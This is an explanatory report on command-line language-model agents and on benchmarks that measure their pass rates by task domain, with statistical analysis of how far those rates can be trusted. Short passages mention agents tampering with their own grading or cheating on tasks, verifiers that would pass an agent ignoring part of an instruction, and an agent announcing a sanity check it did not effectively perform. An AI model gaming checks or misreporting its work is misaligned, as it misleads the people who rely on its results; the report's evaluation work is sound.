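# Uneven performance of language-model agents across command-line task domains

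## How a command-line agent works and how it is tested

A command-line agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model issues a command, the computer runs it, and the model reads the output before it decides what to do next. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google all work this way. Researchers test these agents by giving them whole tasks on an isolated computer and then checking the state of the computer afterward. Agents succeed far more often at some kinds of work than at others. For example, they are good at building software but much weaker at scripting, debugging and performance work. This unevenness matters because developers and researchers often speak of a general ability to use tools, which should carry over from one kind of work to another.

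### Shells, exit codes and containers

A shell is the program that reads typed commands and runs them. The manual for Bash, the most widely used shell on Linux, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language (GNU, *What is a shell?*). A user can type one command and wait for its output, or save many commands in a file, with variables, conditions and loops, and run the file as a new command.

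A command has up to three parts, which *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) calls the utility, the flags and the arguments. In `grep -l "TODO" *.java`, the utility is `grep`, which searches text. The flag `-l` makes it print only the names of matching files, and the arguments give the pattern and the files to search. A vertical bar, or pipe, feeds the output of one command into the next. For example, `du -a . | sort -rh | head -n5` measures everything under the current directory, sorts the list by size and prints the top five lines.

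When a command ends, it returns an exit code, a number between 0 and 255. Under the conventions in GNU's *Exit Status*, zero means success and any other number means failure. The code is 127 if the shell could not find the command, and 128 plus the signal number if a fatal signal killed the program. But `test`, one of the exceptions listed in GNU's *Exit status*, returns 1 when the condition it checks is false. A Bash script normally returns the exit code of its last command, so an earlier command can fail and the script can still return zero.

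A container is a running program, or a group of them, with its own files and its own view of the system. It starts from an image, which is a fixed package of files. According to Docker's *What is a container*, containers started from the same image begin with exactly the same files, and deleting a container deletes whatever it wrote. This suits testing because every agent gets the same starting point and any damage it does stays inside its own container.

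### One turn of the agent loop

A language model produces only text, so another program, the agent framework, has to run the commands. Some writers call this program a harness, but benchmark builders also use that word for the software that runs the test. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) goes through the steps for Codex CLI, using the example of a request to add an architecture diagram to `README.md`.

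The framework first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions, the current directory, the name of the shell, and the user's request. The model replies with a call to the shell tool, such as `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The framework runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. The model can then issue another command based on the output. The loop stops when the model replies with a message to the user instead of a command.

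The model's only information about the machine is this text. If a command changes something without printing anything, the model can detect the change only by running another command. The prompt grows with every command, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex CLI replaces a long history with a shorter version when the total passes a threshold. Shortening the history does not change the machine, so a file that the agent deletes at its third command is still missing at its thirtieth.

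Other frameworks run the same loop but differ in the tools they give the model. Terminus-2, which the makers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench built as a neutral test bed, provides no special tools. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the model sends keystrokes to an open terminal session, and each reply has four fields: an analysis of the current screen, a plan, the commands to type, and a statement of whether the task is complete. The last field is the agent's own judgement, and no one tells it during the run whether the work is right. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, argues that behaviour comes jointly from the model, the framework and the environment, which means that a test result reflects all three and can be attributed to the model alone only with some care.

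### A small task from instruction to verdict

Harbor is an evaluation harness, the software that starts the test environment, runs the agent and records the result. Its *Tutorial* contains a task small enough to follow from end to end. The task concerns an SSH key pair, which lets a user log in to a remote machine and consists of two matching files, one private and one public.

The instruction is to create a key pair in the files `~/.ssh/id_rsa` and `~/.ssh/id_rsa.pub`, without password protection, and it doesn't specify a command. The agent works in a container with Ubuntu Linux 24.04 and the SSH client software, and has 120 seconds. The task also has a reference solution, a sequence of commands known to solve it, which the agent cannot see. Here it is a single line, `ssh-keygen -t rsa -f ~/.ssh/id_rsa -N ""`, where the flags set the key type, the file and an empty password.

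Once the agent has stopped, the harness runs the verifier, the automatic tests that decide whether the final state is correct. In this task there are three:

- Both files exist.
- Only the owner can read and write the private file, while everyone can read the public one.
- The public key begins with `ssh-rsa` and has at least one further part.

If all three pass, a script writes a 1 to a results file; otherwise it writes a 0. An agent's pass rate is the share of its attempts that the verifier accepts. Harbor also allows partial scores, according to its *Differences from Terminal-Bench*, but pass rates use only the all-or-nothing result.

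Even this toy task has gaps between what the instruction requires and what the verifier checks. None of the tests checks the password, so an agent that ignored the second half of the instruction would pass. The instruction also mentions RSA only in the file names, and recent versions of `ssh-keygen` create a different type of key, Ed25519, by default. An agent that leaves out `-t rsa` can therefore create a usable key pair with an exit code of zero and still fail the task.

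Benchmark builders routinely check for bad verifiers. Harbor's check is to run the reference solution as if it were an agent and confirm that it scores 1. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark made from recordings of people's terminal sessions, adds two more checks. An attempt that does nothing must fail every test, and an incomplete version of the reference solution must fail at least one. These checks catch tests that are impossible or trivial to pass. They would not catch either flaw in the SSH task, because the reference solution happens to set an empty password and specify RSA. To find such flaws, a person or another agent has to try a different solution.

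### Four domains of command-line work

A domain is a group of command-line tasks that share a goal. Chu and colleagues sort their tasks into 18 domains and give each task one label, based on the final state the user wants and not on the tools used to reach it. Writing a script that backs up a database every night, for example, counts as a database task. This rule matters most for scripting, because agents write scripts in nearly every kind of task, but the scripting domain includes only tasks in which the script or pipeline is itself the goal.

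Building software means turning source code into a program that runs, along with testing, checking and packaging it. Tools such as `make` and `gradle` read a file of build rules and run the compilers in the right order. One of the first tasks in Terminal-Bench was to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from source code. Chu and colleagues treat environment setup as a separate domain, which covers installing the right versions of languages and libraries before work starts.

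Scripting and automation covers writing or running scripts, pipelines and routines. Besides `bash`, the usual tools are `awk`, which processes text line by line, and `jq`, which extracts values from JSON, a common format for structured data. A typical task would be to extract the failed requests from a directory of JSON logs, count them by hour and write the counts to a file in a prescribed layout.

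The goal of debugging is to diagnose a problem, or sometimes to confirm that a program behaves correctly. Suppose a server quits a few seconds after it starts. The agent can use `gdb` to halt the program and inspect its variables. It can also use `strace` to list the program's requests to the operating system, which may show that the program looked for a configuration file that does not exist. The agent then has to infer the cause from this output.

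Chu and colleagues define performance optimisation as measuring, profiling or benchmarking how fast something runs. The name is slightly misleading, because the agent does not have to make anything faster. `perf` samples a running program to show where the processor spends its time, and `hyperfine` runs a command repeatedly and reports the timings. An agent might have to find out which of two compression programs is faster on a given file and record the figures.

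Other researchers divide tasks differently. Pi and colleagues use nine domains for their training tasks, including debugging but not scripting or performance. A pass rate for scripting therefore means little without the list of categories used.

### Why correct commands can add up to a failed task

Call-level reliability is how often single commands or tool calls are well formed and run without error. Task-level reliability is how often the whole task ends in the required state. Neither rate can be inferred from the other.

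Agents fail more often on longer tasks partly because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a task needs *n* steps and an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, its chance of getting all of them right is *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, it completes a 20-step task about 67% of the time and a 50-step task about 36% of the time. Real agents can do better than this formula predicts because they can notice an error message and try again, but they can also do worse because a single wrong assumption can spoil every later step.

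The second problem is that a command can run without error and still be wrong. Chu and colleagues describe a build task that required `make build-v5`, which builds the target of that name. The agent typed `make -f Makefile-v5`, which tells `make` to read its rules from a different file. The command looks plausible, but it did not produce the required state, and the verifier rejected the result. In another of their tasks, an agent followed a sensible procedure to configure network rules for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. However, it wrote the rules in Kubernetes's own syntax, when the instruction required the syntax of an add-on called Calico.

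In an early run on Terminal-Bench, the agent had to fit two known peaks in a Raman spectrum, a record of light intensity from a laboratory instrument. The file listed wavelengths in nanometres, but the agent treated them as wavenumbers, the more usual unit. The fitting routine returned nonsense, including negative peak heights. Every program had run without error, so no exit code indicated a problem, and the agent did not notice one even after announcing a sanity check on the results.

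Near misses like these seem to be common. Chu and colleagues count 66.4% of failed runs as following a reasonable procedure but ending in a state with some detail wrong that affects function. They take this as a sign that their verifiers are appropriately strict. But overly strict verifiers would also produce many near misses, so the figure is better evidence of how agents fail than of whether the tests are fair.

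The reverse is just as common. An agent calls a program that is not installed, gets exit code 127, installs it and goes on to produce a correct result. The failed call appears in the call-level record but does not affect the task-level result. Outcome tests ignore such detours by design. Bin and colleagues consider this a weakness of current evaluation because a final verdict reveals little about how an agent checks its work or recovers from mistakes.

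### From single commands to whole tasks

The first tests of language models on the command line required much less. For NL2Bash, in 2018, Lin and colleagues hired freelancers to collect Bash commands from the web and describe each in one English sentence, which produced 9,305 pairs. A model had to produce the command from the sentence. The collection left out commands with variables, loops or redirection of output to files, because these need context to interpret, so a model had no state to track and only one step to complete. The best system at the time got the full command right on its first guess in 36% of cases.

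Three freelancers judged each answer by majority vote, and nobody ran the commands. Lin and colleagues noted that no general procedure can establish whether two Bash commands are equivalent, and they left running both and comparing the results to future work. Reading alone can miss errors, as one of their own examples shows. For "display the 5 largest files in the current directory and its sub-directories", the corpus gives the `du` pipeline from the start of this section's account of the shell. The pipeline runs without error, but `du -a` lists directories as well as files, so the first of its five lines is always the current directory itself.

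InterCode, a 2023 benchmark, ran the model's commands and returned the output as feedback. Terminal-Bench followed in 2025 with whole tasks. Its first release had 80, each with its own container, a human-verified solution and a set of tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor came out together on 7 November 2025, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*.

Whole tasks have more parts that can be wrong. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited the 89 tasks of version 2.0 and found defects in 28, including overly prescriptive instructions, verifiers that checked too little and environments altered by changes in outside software. They released the repairs as version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed, which suggests that the defects had distorted the agents' absolute scores more than the comparison between them.

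Romero Calvo, He and colleagues (2026) announced version 3.0 in *Terminal-Bench 3.0* in July 2026. It has 74 tasks in seven domains and extends well beyond shell work to mechanical designs, musical scores and formal proofs. The harness now copies the agent's finished files into a second container and runs the verifier there, to make it harder for an agent to tamper with its own grading. Before accepting a task, Terminal-Bench reviewers also have an agent try to cheat on it.

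The newest version of Terminal-Bench, 4.0, is a revision rather than a new generation of the test. It repairs 19 tasks, removes eight and gives agents a flat limit of eight hours. Terminal-Bench has adopted its numbering scheme from software, and the first digit changes whenever a revision to the tasks or their resources requires running the agents again. Scores from versions with different first digits are therefore not comparable.

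## Pass rates by domain and how far they can be trusted

The pass rates by domain come from TerminalWorld, a benchmark that Chu and colleagues released in May 2026. The eight models they tested passed an average of 87.5% of environment-setup tasks and 78.1% of build tasks, but only 39.1% of scripting tasks. The gap between building and scripting is probably too large to be due to chance. The rates for debugging and performance are much less certain because they are based on so few tasks.

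### From 80,870 recordings to 200 tasks

TerminalWorld's tasks began as recordings on asciinema, a website where people share terminal sessions. Each recording has a transcript of the commands and their output. Chu and colleagues collected 80,870 recordings and kept 9,492. They discarded sessions that were very short, contained private data or destructive commands, or used a full-screen program such as the text editor `vim`. They also discarded sessions that a Linux container could not reproduce, such as those that needed Windows.

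Language models did most of the conversion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each transcript into an instruction and a reference solution. Claude Code then built a container and repaired it until the reference solution ran with an exit code of zero, which succeeded for 5,035 recordings. Finally, Claude Code wrote a verifier for each task and tried to revise it until the verifier accepted the reference solution and rejected empty and incomplete attempts. Only 1,530 tasks passed this stage.

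These steps favour sessions that an agent can rebuild easily. Over 90% of the containers that never worked failed because Claude Code used up its budget or the harness crashed. An agent that can rebuild a task's environment probably has a better chance of solving the task too, so the surviving tasks may be easier for agents than the original recordings were. The recordings are also mostly planned demonstrations, according to Chu and colleagues, and someone who records a demonstration usually knows the answer in advance. The debugging tasks therefore probably contain few bugs as hard to fix as the ones programmers meet at work.

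Three of the researchers examined a random sample of 150 tasks to check whether they had kept the purpose of the recordings. By majority vote, they judged 90.7% faithful. Some of the others left out the recording's main goal and kept only a secondary step.

Chu and colleagues tested the models on only 200 of the 1,530 tasks, a subset they call TerminalWorld-Verified. Four of the researchers ran each reference solution by hand and checked that the instruction stated everything the verifier tested. They kept the mix of domains roughly the same but chose more complex tasks within each domain.

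This choice affected some domains much more than others. The average reference solution for a scripting task has 13.3 commands in the subset and 9.7 in the full benchmark, an increase of 37%. The increase is 17% for build tasks and only 2% for environment setup. Pass rates in TerminalWorld tend to fall as solutions get longer, so the subset may exaggerate how much harder scripting is. But length can't be the only reason scripting is harder, because build solutions are even longer, at 16.7 commands on average.

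### Eight models on one framework

All eight models ran on Terminus-2, the neutral framework from Terminal-Bench, so that differences between frameworks would not distort the comparison. Each model used its provider's default reasoning setting and had no limit on the number of turns. The scores count one attempt per task. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the most tasks, 62.5% of the 200, and MiniMax M2.7 passed the fewest, 49.0%. The average was 54.8%.

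The per-domain pass rates cover 179 of the 200 tasks. On each of the other 21, the harness failed for at least one model before the model could start. Sometimes Terminus-2 sent its first command before the terminal was ready, which could happen on any task. In other cases, a large container took too long to start. These slow starts exclude tasks with heavy software, so the missing tasks may not be typical.

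Some models' relative rankings change from one domain to another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 passed 46.9% of the scripting tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 37.5%, although Opus 4.7 was five points ahead overall. Opus 4.7 was slightly below the eight-model average on scripting, but it passed 83.3% of the cloud infrastructure tasks and 67.9% of the container tasks. Chu and colleagues take these ranking changes, together with the gaps between domains, as evidence that current models lack robust tool use.

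The harness also cut every container off from the network to stop agents from downloading solutions, but some tasks seem to require network access. On the benchmark's website, Chu and colleagues show a task from the verified subset in which the agent must download James Joyce's *Ulysses* from Project Gutenberg and analyse its word sequences. In another, it must back up a directory to Google Cloud Storage. An agent can do either task only if the container includes a local substitute for the outside service.

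Many containers probably include what the agent needs, since environment setup normally involves downloads but has the highest pass rate of the domains that Chu and colleagues single out. But if a substitute is missing, the task is impossible, so failing it doesn't show that the agent lacks skill.

### What the labels cover

Chu and colleagues label each task by its goal, so scripting is something of a leftover category for tasks with no more specific goal. It is still the largest domain, with 350 of the 1,530 tasks.

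The scripting label covers more than writing shell scripts, so its 39.1% pass rate doesn't measure how often agents write correct ones. In the website's example of a scripting task, the agent has to show that several programming languages work on the machine by running a "Hello World" program in each and collecting the output. Another researcher might reasonably file this under environment setup. The label also covers tasks in which the agent feeds prepared input to a program that would normally wait for a person to type.

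The performance label covers measuring speed, not improving it. In the website's example, the agent measures how long messages take to pass through two configurations of Kafka, a system that carries data between programs, and saves the results. So the 28.1% pass rate is poor evidence about whether agents can make a slow program faster.

The labels "software build & test" and "debugging & testing" also overlap, since both include checking that a program works. Their average pass rates are 39 points apart, so reclassifying a few borderline tasks could noticeably change the average for the smaller category.

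### How many tasks are behind each rate

The percentages give a good idea of how many tasks each domain had. If eight models attempt *n* tasks, the average pass rate must be a whole number of passes divided by 8*n* attempts. A rate of 28.1% fits 9 passes in 32 attempts, or four performance tasks, and 39.3% fits 22 in 56, or seven debugging tasks. The scripting rate fits 100 in 256, or 32 tasks, and the build rate fits 125 in 160, or 20 tasks.

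These counts are inferred, and others, such as eight performance tasks or 16 build tasks, also fit some of the percentages. The smaller performance count is more plausible because the full benchmark has only 14 such tasks, and a proportional share of the subset would be about two. The subset originally had 35 scripting tasks and 23 build tasks, so counts of 32 and 20 would mean that harness errors removed three from each.

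The method also gives the correct number of tasks where the true number is available. Opus 4.7's pass rates of 83.3% and 67.9% correspond to 5 of 6 cloud tasks and 19 of 28 container tasks, and the subset does contain 6 and 28 such tasks. The method does not work for environment setup, which has 14 tasks in the subset, because the 87.5% pass rate is seven-eighths, which fits many different task counts.

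We can use these counts to estimate how much luck could affect each rate. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the rate that a very large set of similar tasks would give. For *n* tasks with an average pass rate *p*, it is at most √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*).

| Domain | Tasks in the full benchmark | Tasks behind the rate (inferred) | Average pass rate, May 2026 | Largest standard error |
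|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment setup | 100 | up to 14 | 87.5% | 8.8 points with 14 tasks |
| Software build and test | 212 | 20 | 78.1% | 9.2 points |
| Debugging and testing | 36 | 7 | 39.3% | 18.5 points |
| Scripting and automation | 350 | 32 | 39.1% | 8.6 points |
| Performance optimisation | 14 | 4 | 28.1% | 22.5 points |

The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For building and scripting, this is √(9.2² + 8.6²), or about 12.6 points, so the 39.0-point gap is 3.1 times its standard error. For building and debugging, the gap is almost the same size but the standard error is 20.6 points, so the ratio is only 1.9. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two before they treat a difference as more than chance.

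Gaps singled out after seeing the results because they look large are more likely to be due to chance. The 18 domains form 153 pairs, and if all the domains were equally hard, roughly nine pairs would still differ by at least 1.9 standard errors. Only about 0.3 pairs, on average, would differ by at least 3.1. The difference between building and scripting is therefore fairly reliable, but the debugging result is not reliable on its own.

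The formula is unreliable for the performance domain because four tasks are too few for the usual approximations. A single extra task that all eight models passed would raise the domain's average from 28.1% to 42.5%. The results are also too imprecise to identify the weakest of the three weak domains. The gap between scripting and performance, for example, is 11 points, about half its standard error.

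The swap between Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 is also weak evidence. Their pass rates correspond to 15 of 32 scripting tasks for Kimi and 12 for Opus 4.7. The evidence for Kimi is strongest if it solved every task Opus 4.7 solved and three more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that the same model solved all three tasks on which they differed.

### Why eight models do not multiply the sample

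The formula should use 20, the number of build tasks, rather than 160, the number of attempts the eight models made at them, because attempts at the same task are not independent. An obscure tool makes a task hard for every model, and a faulty verifier can fail all of them. If all eight models passed and failed the same tasks, testing all eight would reveal no more about how hard the domain is than testing one.

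How much the extra models help depends on how often they agree. If ρ is the correlation between two models' results on the same task, and *m* is the number of models, the squared standard error is

*p*(1−*p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m*−1)ρ)/*m*.

When ρ is 1, the second factor is also 1, which gives the largest possible error from the table. When ρ is 0, having eight models reduces the standard error by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The true standard error must be somewhere in between. If ρ is 0.5, the standard errors shrink by a quarter, and the gap between building and debugging rises from 1.9 to 2.5 standard errors. So the debugging gap may well be real, but the published rates are not enough to establish it.

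An undated analysis on the forum LessWrong, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, covers 52,104 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Treating all the attempts as independent makes the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be. When tasks rather than attempts were treated as independent, 24 of 25 pairs of adjacent leaderboard entries were too close to separate.

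Running the same models on all 1,530 TerminalWorld tasks would make the pass rates more reliable for some domains. If the rates stayed the same, the gap between building and debugging would grow to about 4.5 standard errors even in the worst case. But the full benchmark has only 14 performance tasks, so their pass rate would still have a standard error of up to 12 points, and testing more models on these tasks would not solve that problem.

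### A second benchmark with older models

A separate test also found that agents did best at building. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DevOps-Gym*, published results in January 2026 for models from 2025. DevOps is the work of building, releasing and running software. The benchmark has about 700 tasks from more than 30 projects in the programming languages Java and Go, in four stages:

- **Build and configuration** (54 tasks): repair a broken build or create a new one, for example by moving a project from the build tool Maven to its rival Gradle.
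- **Monitoring** (34 tasks): watch a running program without seeing its source code and name what is wrong, such as a memory leak.
- **Issue resolving** (310 tasks): fix a bug from a written description.
- **Test generation** (310 tasks): write a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the corrected code.

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet, passed 51.85% of build tasks, 20.56% of monitoring tasks, 23.87% of issue-resolving tasks and 13.87% of test-generation tasks. By the same calculation as before, the build rate is 3.2 standard errors above the monitoring rate and 3.9 above the issue-resolving rate. The gap between monitoring and issue resolving could easily be due to chance.

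The DevOps-Gym results support the idea that agents are better at building than at diagnosing and fixing faults, and they come from a different research team using different tasks and models. However, the pass rates are not comparable with TerminalWorld's, and DevOps-Gym has no separate category for scripting. Its monitoring tasks only roughly match TerminalWorld's debugging or performance tasks, because the agent has to recognise a fault that develops over several minutes.

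The order of the stages also depends on the framework. Tang and colleagues ran Claude 4 Sonnet on four of them:

| Framework with Claude 4 Sonnet | Build | Monitoring | Issue resolving | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 51.85% | 20.56% | 23.87% | 13.87% |
| OpenHands | 42.59% | 14.70% | 23.87% | 11.61% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 29.62% | 2.91% | 5.16% | 0.98% |
| Aider | 5.55% | 0.00% | 9.67% | 2.25% |

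Building had the highest pass rate in six of the eight combinations of model and framework. The two exceptions, the agent using Aider and DeepSeek-V3.1 on OpenHands, did worse at building than at resolving issues. DeepSeek-V3.1 on OpenHands passed 11.11% of build tasks and 14.20% of issue-resolving tasks. For Claude 4 Sonnet, switching frameworks changed the build pass rate by 46 percentage points, more than the largest gap between stages for any one agent.

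### How much the framework changes a score

In TerminalWorld, the framework appears to matter a lot at first, but much of the difference comes from the harness. Terminus-2 runs outside the task's container and needs only a working shell inside it. The other frameworks have to be inside the container, and about 10% of the tasks use old versions of Linux whose package servers no longer work. On these, the harness often could not install the framework, and the agent never started. Chu and colleagues report scores both with and without such errors:

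| Framework with Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | Pass rate on 200 tasks | Harness errors | Pass rate without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminus-2 | 62.5% | 7 | 64.8% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% | 9 | 60.7% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 52.0% | 26 | 59.8% |
| OpenHands | 45.0% | 43 | 57.3% |

Leaving out the errors reduces the range from 17.5 points to 7.5. The gap also shrinks for GPT-5.5, which scored five points lower on Codex CLI than on Terminus-2, but only half a point lower without the errors. The corrected rates are not perfectly comparable either, because each framework lost a different set of tasks. It is also puzzling that the stated settings cut the containers off from the network, since a framework such as Claude Code has to contact a model over the internet from inside the container.

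Chu and colleagues conclude that frameworks mainly affect cost and have little effect on the model's ability, but other tests have found larger effects. In *Matching Matters*, Chi, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on the same 30 tasks in each of four frameworks. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed nine tasks on Kimi Code CLI and 18 on Codex CLI, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed 16 or 17 on all four. No framework was best for every model. Each combination was run only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but a change from nine to 18 is hard to explain that way.

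On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that moving an OpenAI model from Codex CLI to Terminus-2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so Terminus-2's slowness seems to have been the main problem. Slowness probably had little effect in TerminalWorld, where each model ran out of time on at most 13 of the 200 tasks.

The DevOps-Gym results show that a framework can help some kinds of work more than others. TerminalWorld's averages by domain cover eight models on one framework, Terminus-2, so they may not hold for the same models on other frameworks.

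### Faulty tasks and limited resources

Faulty tasks cause some failures. On 6 May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) explained what had been wrong with the 28 faulty tasks in version 2.0. In nine of them, outside software had changed since the task was written. Eight others allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. The remaining problem was that instructions did not match the tests.

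Buchanan and colleagues later gave a fuller breakdown, in which 57% of the 28 tasks had a mismatch between instruction and verifier and 43% were affected by outside changes. One task, for example, was to speed up a database query. An agent could follow the instruction fully and still fail, because the verifier required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical and the instruction did not include that requirement.

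The repairs described in the previous section raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of agents. The stable ranking is weaker evidence that comparisons between domains are reliable, because a faulty task tends to lower every agent's score, but only in its own domain. It can therefore leave the ranking intact while creating or widening a gap between domains. For instance, if one of TerminalWorld's four performance tasks were impossible, the average on the other three would be 37.5%, compared with 28.1% on all four.

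TerminalWorld's human reviewers should have caught some of these faults, especially requirements missing from the instructions. They are less likely to have caught verifiers that reject an unusual but valid solution, because they followed the reference solution. Chu and colleagues found that agents often passed with commands quite unlike those in the reference solution. This is some evidence against the problem, but the verifiers could still reject other valid solutions.

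Even a fair instruction can be misunderstood. Chi and colleagues used agents' earlier attempts to find unclear points in task instructions, and then wrote clarified versions. For example, one task asked the agent to count the undefeated fighters in each weight class, and the new version specified that "undefeated" meant zero losses. Across 16 tasks, such changes raised the average reward of Qwen3.6-Plus on Codex CLI from 0.276 to 0.674 out of 1. This overstates the benefit, since the researchers kept a new wording only if it earned a higher reward or the same reward at lower cost. But wordings made for one agent often helped others too, which suggests that some of the original failures came from unclear instructions.

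The computer that runs the test also affects pass rates. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported a six-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Compiling a large program takes far more memory and processor time than editing a text file, so a tight limit would presumably lower the pass rate on build tasks more than on scripting tasks. If TerminalWorld's limits were too tight, looser ones might even widen the gap between the two.

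Finally, the same agent can get a different score when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks. An agent's single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Tang and colleagues repeated 50 DevOps-Gym tasks five times with Claude Code and Claude 4 Sonnet, and the pass rate ranged from 16% to 22%. This variation doesn't weaken the earlier calculation for TerminalWorld's domains, because the largest standard error already allows for it. But it is another reason to distrust small differences between two models within one domain.

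### Newer models and larger tests

Building is hard for agents in some benchmarks. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, using the LemonHarness framework, passed an average of 91.76% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks over three runs in May 2026. The hardest remaining tasks included complex builds, training machine-learning models and multi-step validation. TerminalWorld's high pass rate on build tasks therefore applies to the kinds of project that people demonstrate in recordings, and an expert can write much harder ones.

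All the TerminalWorld scores date from May 2026, and newer models have been released since. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 have already been tested on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Newer models could narrow the gaps between domains or raise every pass rate without narrowing them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the May scores.

Changes to the tests will complicate comparisons over time. Version 4.0 dropped two tasks because the latest models solved them in all five attempts. Removing easy tasks makes sense for a test that has to separate the best agents, but if most of them belong to one domain, that domain's pass rate falls even though the agents are no worse at the work.

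A test meant to compare domains needs many tasks in each. Alibaba's *Terminal Bench Pro*, from 2025, has 400 tasks spread evenly over eight categories, and criticises earlier benchmarks for categories too small to give stable scores. An even split would put 50 tasks in each category. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error for one category would be 7 points, and two categories would have to differ by about 20 points for the gap to reach two standard errors. Half of the tasks are private, and with only the public half the gap would have to be about 28 points. The benchmark has a category for debugging but none for building, scripting or performance, so it cannot directly test most of TerminalWorld's gaps between domains.

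## Building software and setting up environments

Agents do well at building software partly because a failed build usually produces an error message that points to the next step. They do worse when they have to design a build themselves, or when a mistake produces no error. A build can also finish without errors and produce a program that doesn't work.

### The build-repair loop

Suppose an agent has to compile a C program on a fresh Ubuntu machine. It runs `make`, and the compiler stops with the error `fatal error: openssl/ssl.h: No such file or directory`. The missing file belongs to OpenSSL, an encryption library, and Ubuntu supplies it in the package `libssl-dev`. The agent installs that package and runs `make` again. The compiler gets further, then stops at `zlib.h`, a file from a compression library. The agent installs `zlib1g-dev` and runs `make` a third time, and the build finishes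 with an exit code of zero.

The agent can do all this without understanding the program, because each error message contains the name of the missing file. A change in the error shows that the agent's last step worked. Installing an unnecessary package after a wrong guess usually does no harm.

Some systems make it even easier to recover from wrong guesses. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes Repo2Run, which sets up Python projects. It saves a snapshot of the container before any command that might change it, and restores the snapshot if the command returns a nonzero exit code. Repo2Run had a success rate of 86.0%, compared with 6.0% for pipreqs. But pipreqs is a weak baseline, because it only lists the packages that the code imports and never runs anything.

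The loop works only if the agent reads the errors. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) had five models set up software from research papers and examined what they did after a command failed. The agents inspected logs and files or changed the command 52.9% of the time in successful runs and 36.3% of the time in unsuccessful ones, where they more often just waited or tried again. Harder tasks could explain part of this difference, since they probably cause both more failures and more fruitless retries.

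Wrong steps can also create new problems. In *SetupX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out that a failed installation can leave conflicting packages behind, and that an apparent fix can cause a new conflict several steps later. By then, the original mistake may be hard to identify from the latest error. In one of their examples, the agent Repo2Run was setting up fhempy, a Python extension for smart-home software, when the installer Poetry found a conflict between the required package versions. The agent repeated similar commands and then switched to another installer, `pip`, which installed different versions and caused a series of new errors.

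Zhou and colleagues' SetupX lets an agent return to any earlier snapshot and gives it a database of past fixes. It succeeded on 92% of 100 Python projects, or 82% without the database. Claude Code succeeded on 73% with the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-Plus. However, Zhou and colleagues designed the language-model agents that judged the results, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the snapshots.

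### Fifty thousand scientific tools

*Deploy-Master* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) reports the largest test of automated building. Of 52,550 attempts to build open-source scientific tools, 50,112 (95.36%) succeeded in a single day.

For each tool, a language model drafted build instructions from the project's files and, if those weren't enough, from a web search. A second model checked the draft against the files and suggested corrections, and the two revised it until it was stable. The system then built a container and ran one short command to check that the tool started. In early experiments, a single model working mainly from the documentation had succeeded only 50–60% of the time. The second model probably accounts for some of the improvement since then, but the final system also drew on more sources and managed computing resources better.

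Success rates were above 95% for most programming languages but lower, at around 90% or higher, for C/C++, Fortran and R. Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute the lower rates to hidden system dependencies. A Python project often has a file listing the packages it needs, while a Fortran simulation may need a particular compiler and several system libraries, such as BLAS for linear algebra, MPI for communication between processes, or CUDA for Nvidia graphics chips. If the project's files don't mention these, the agent has to infer them from errors or from its own knowledge.

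This explanation fits the build-repair loop, since an error message can show that a library is missing but not which version the program expects. But the evidence is only a correlation. A stronger test would be to install the system libraries in advance and see whether the gap between languages disappeared.

The 95% figure also depends on which repositories the researchers attempted. They started with more than 500,000 and filtered out nearly 90%, including those that an agent did not judge to be executable scientific tools. Some of the rejected repositories may have been real tools that were hard to recognise or run.

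### Repairing a build and designing one

Repairing a build means getting existing build rules to work again, while designing one means writing new rules, for example to move a project from Maven to Gradle or to prepare a release for several operating systems. Designing a build requires knowing what the finished build should do, and error messages show only part of that.

Tang and colleagues' DevOps-Gym includes both repair and design tasks. Claude Code with Claude 4 Sonnet passed 6 of the 18 design tasks (33%): 2 of 8 migrations, 1 of 5 release tasks, 1 of 2 tasks that added a plugin and 2 of 3 version upgrades. Its overall build score implies that it passed 22 of the other 36 tasks (61%), and most of those were repairs. The gap is about two standard errors. Of the seven combinations of model and framework with published design scores, six did worse on design than on the other tasks; the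 exception used mini-SWE-agent. No combination passed more than three migrations or one release task.

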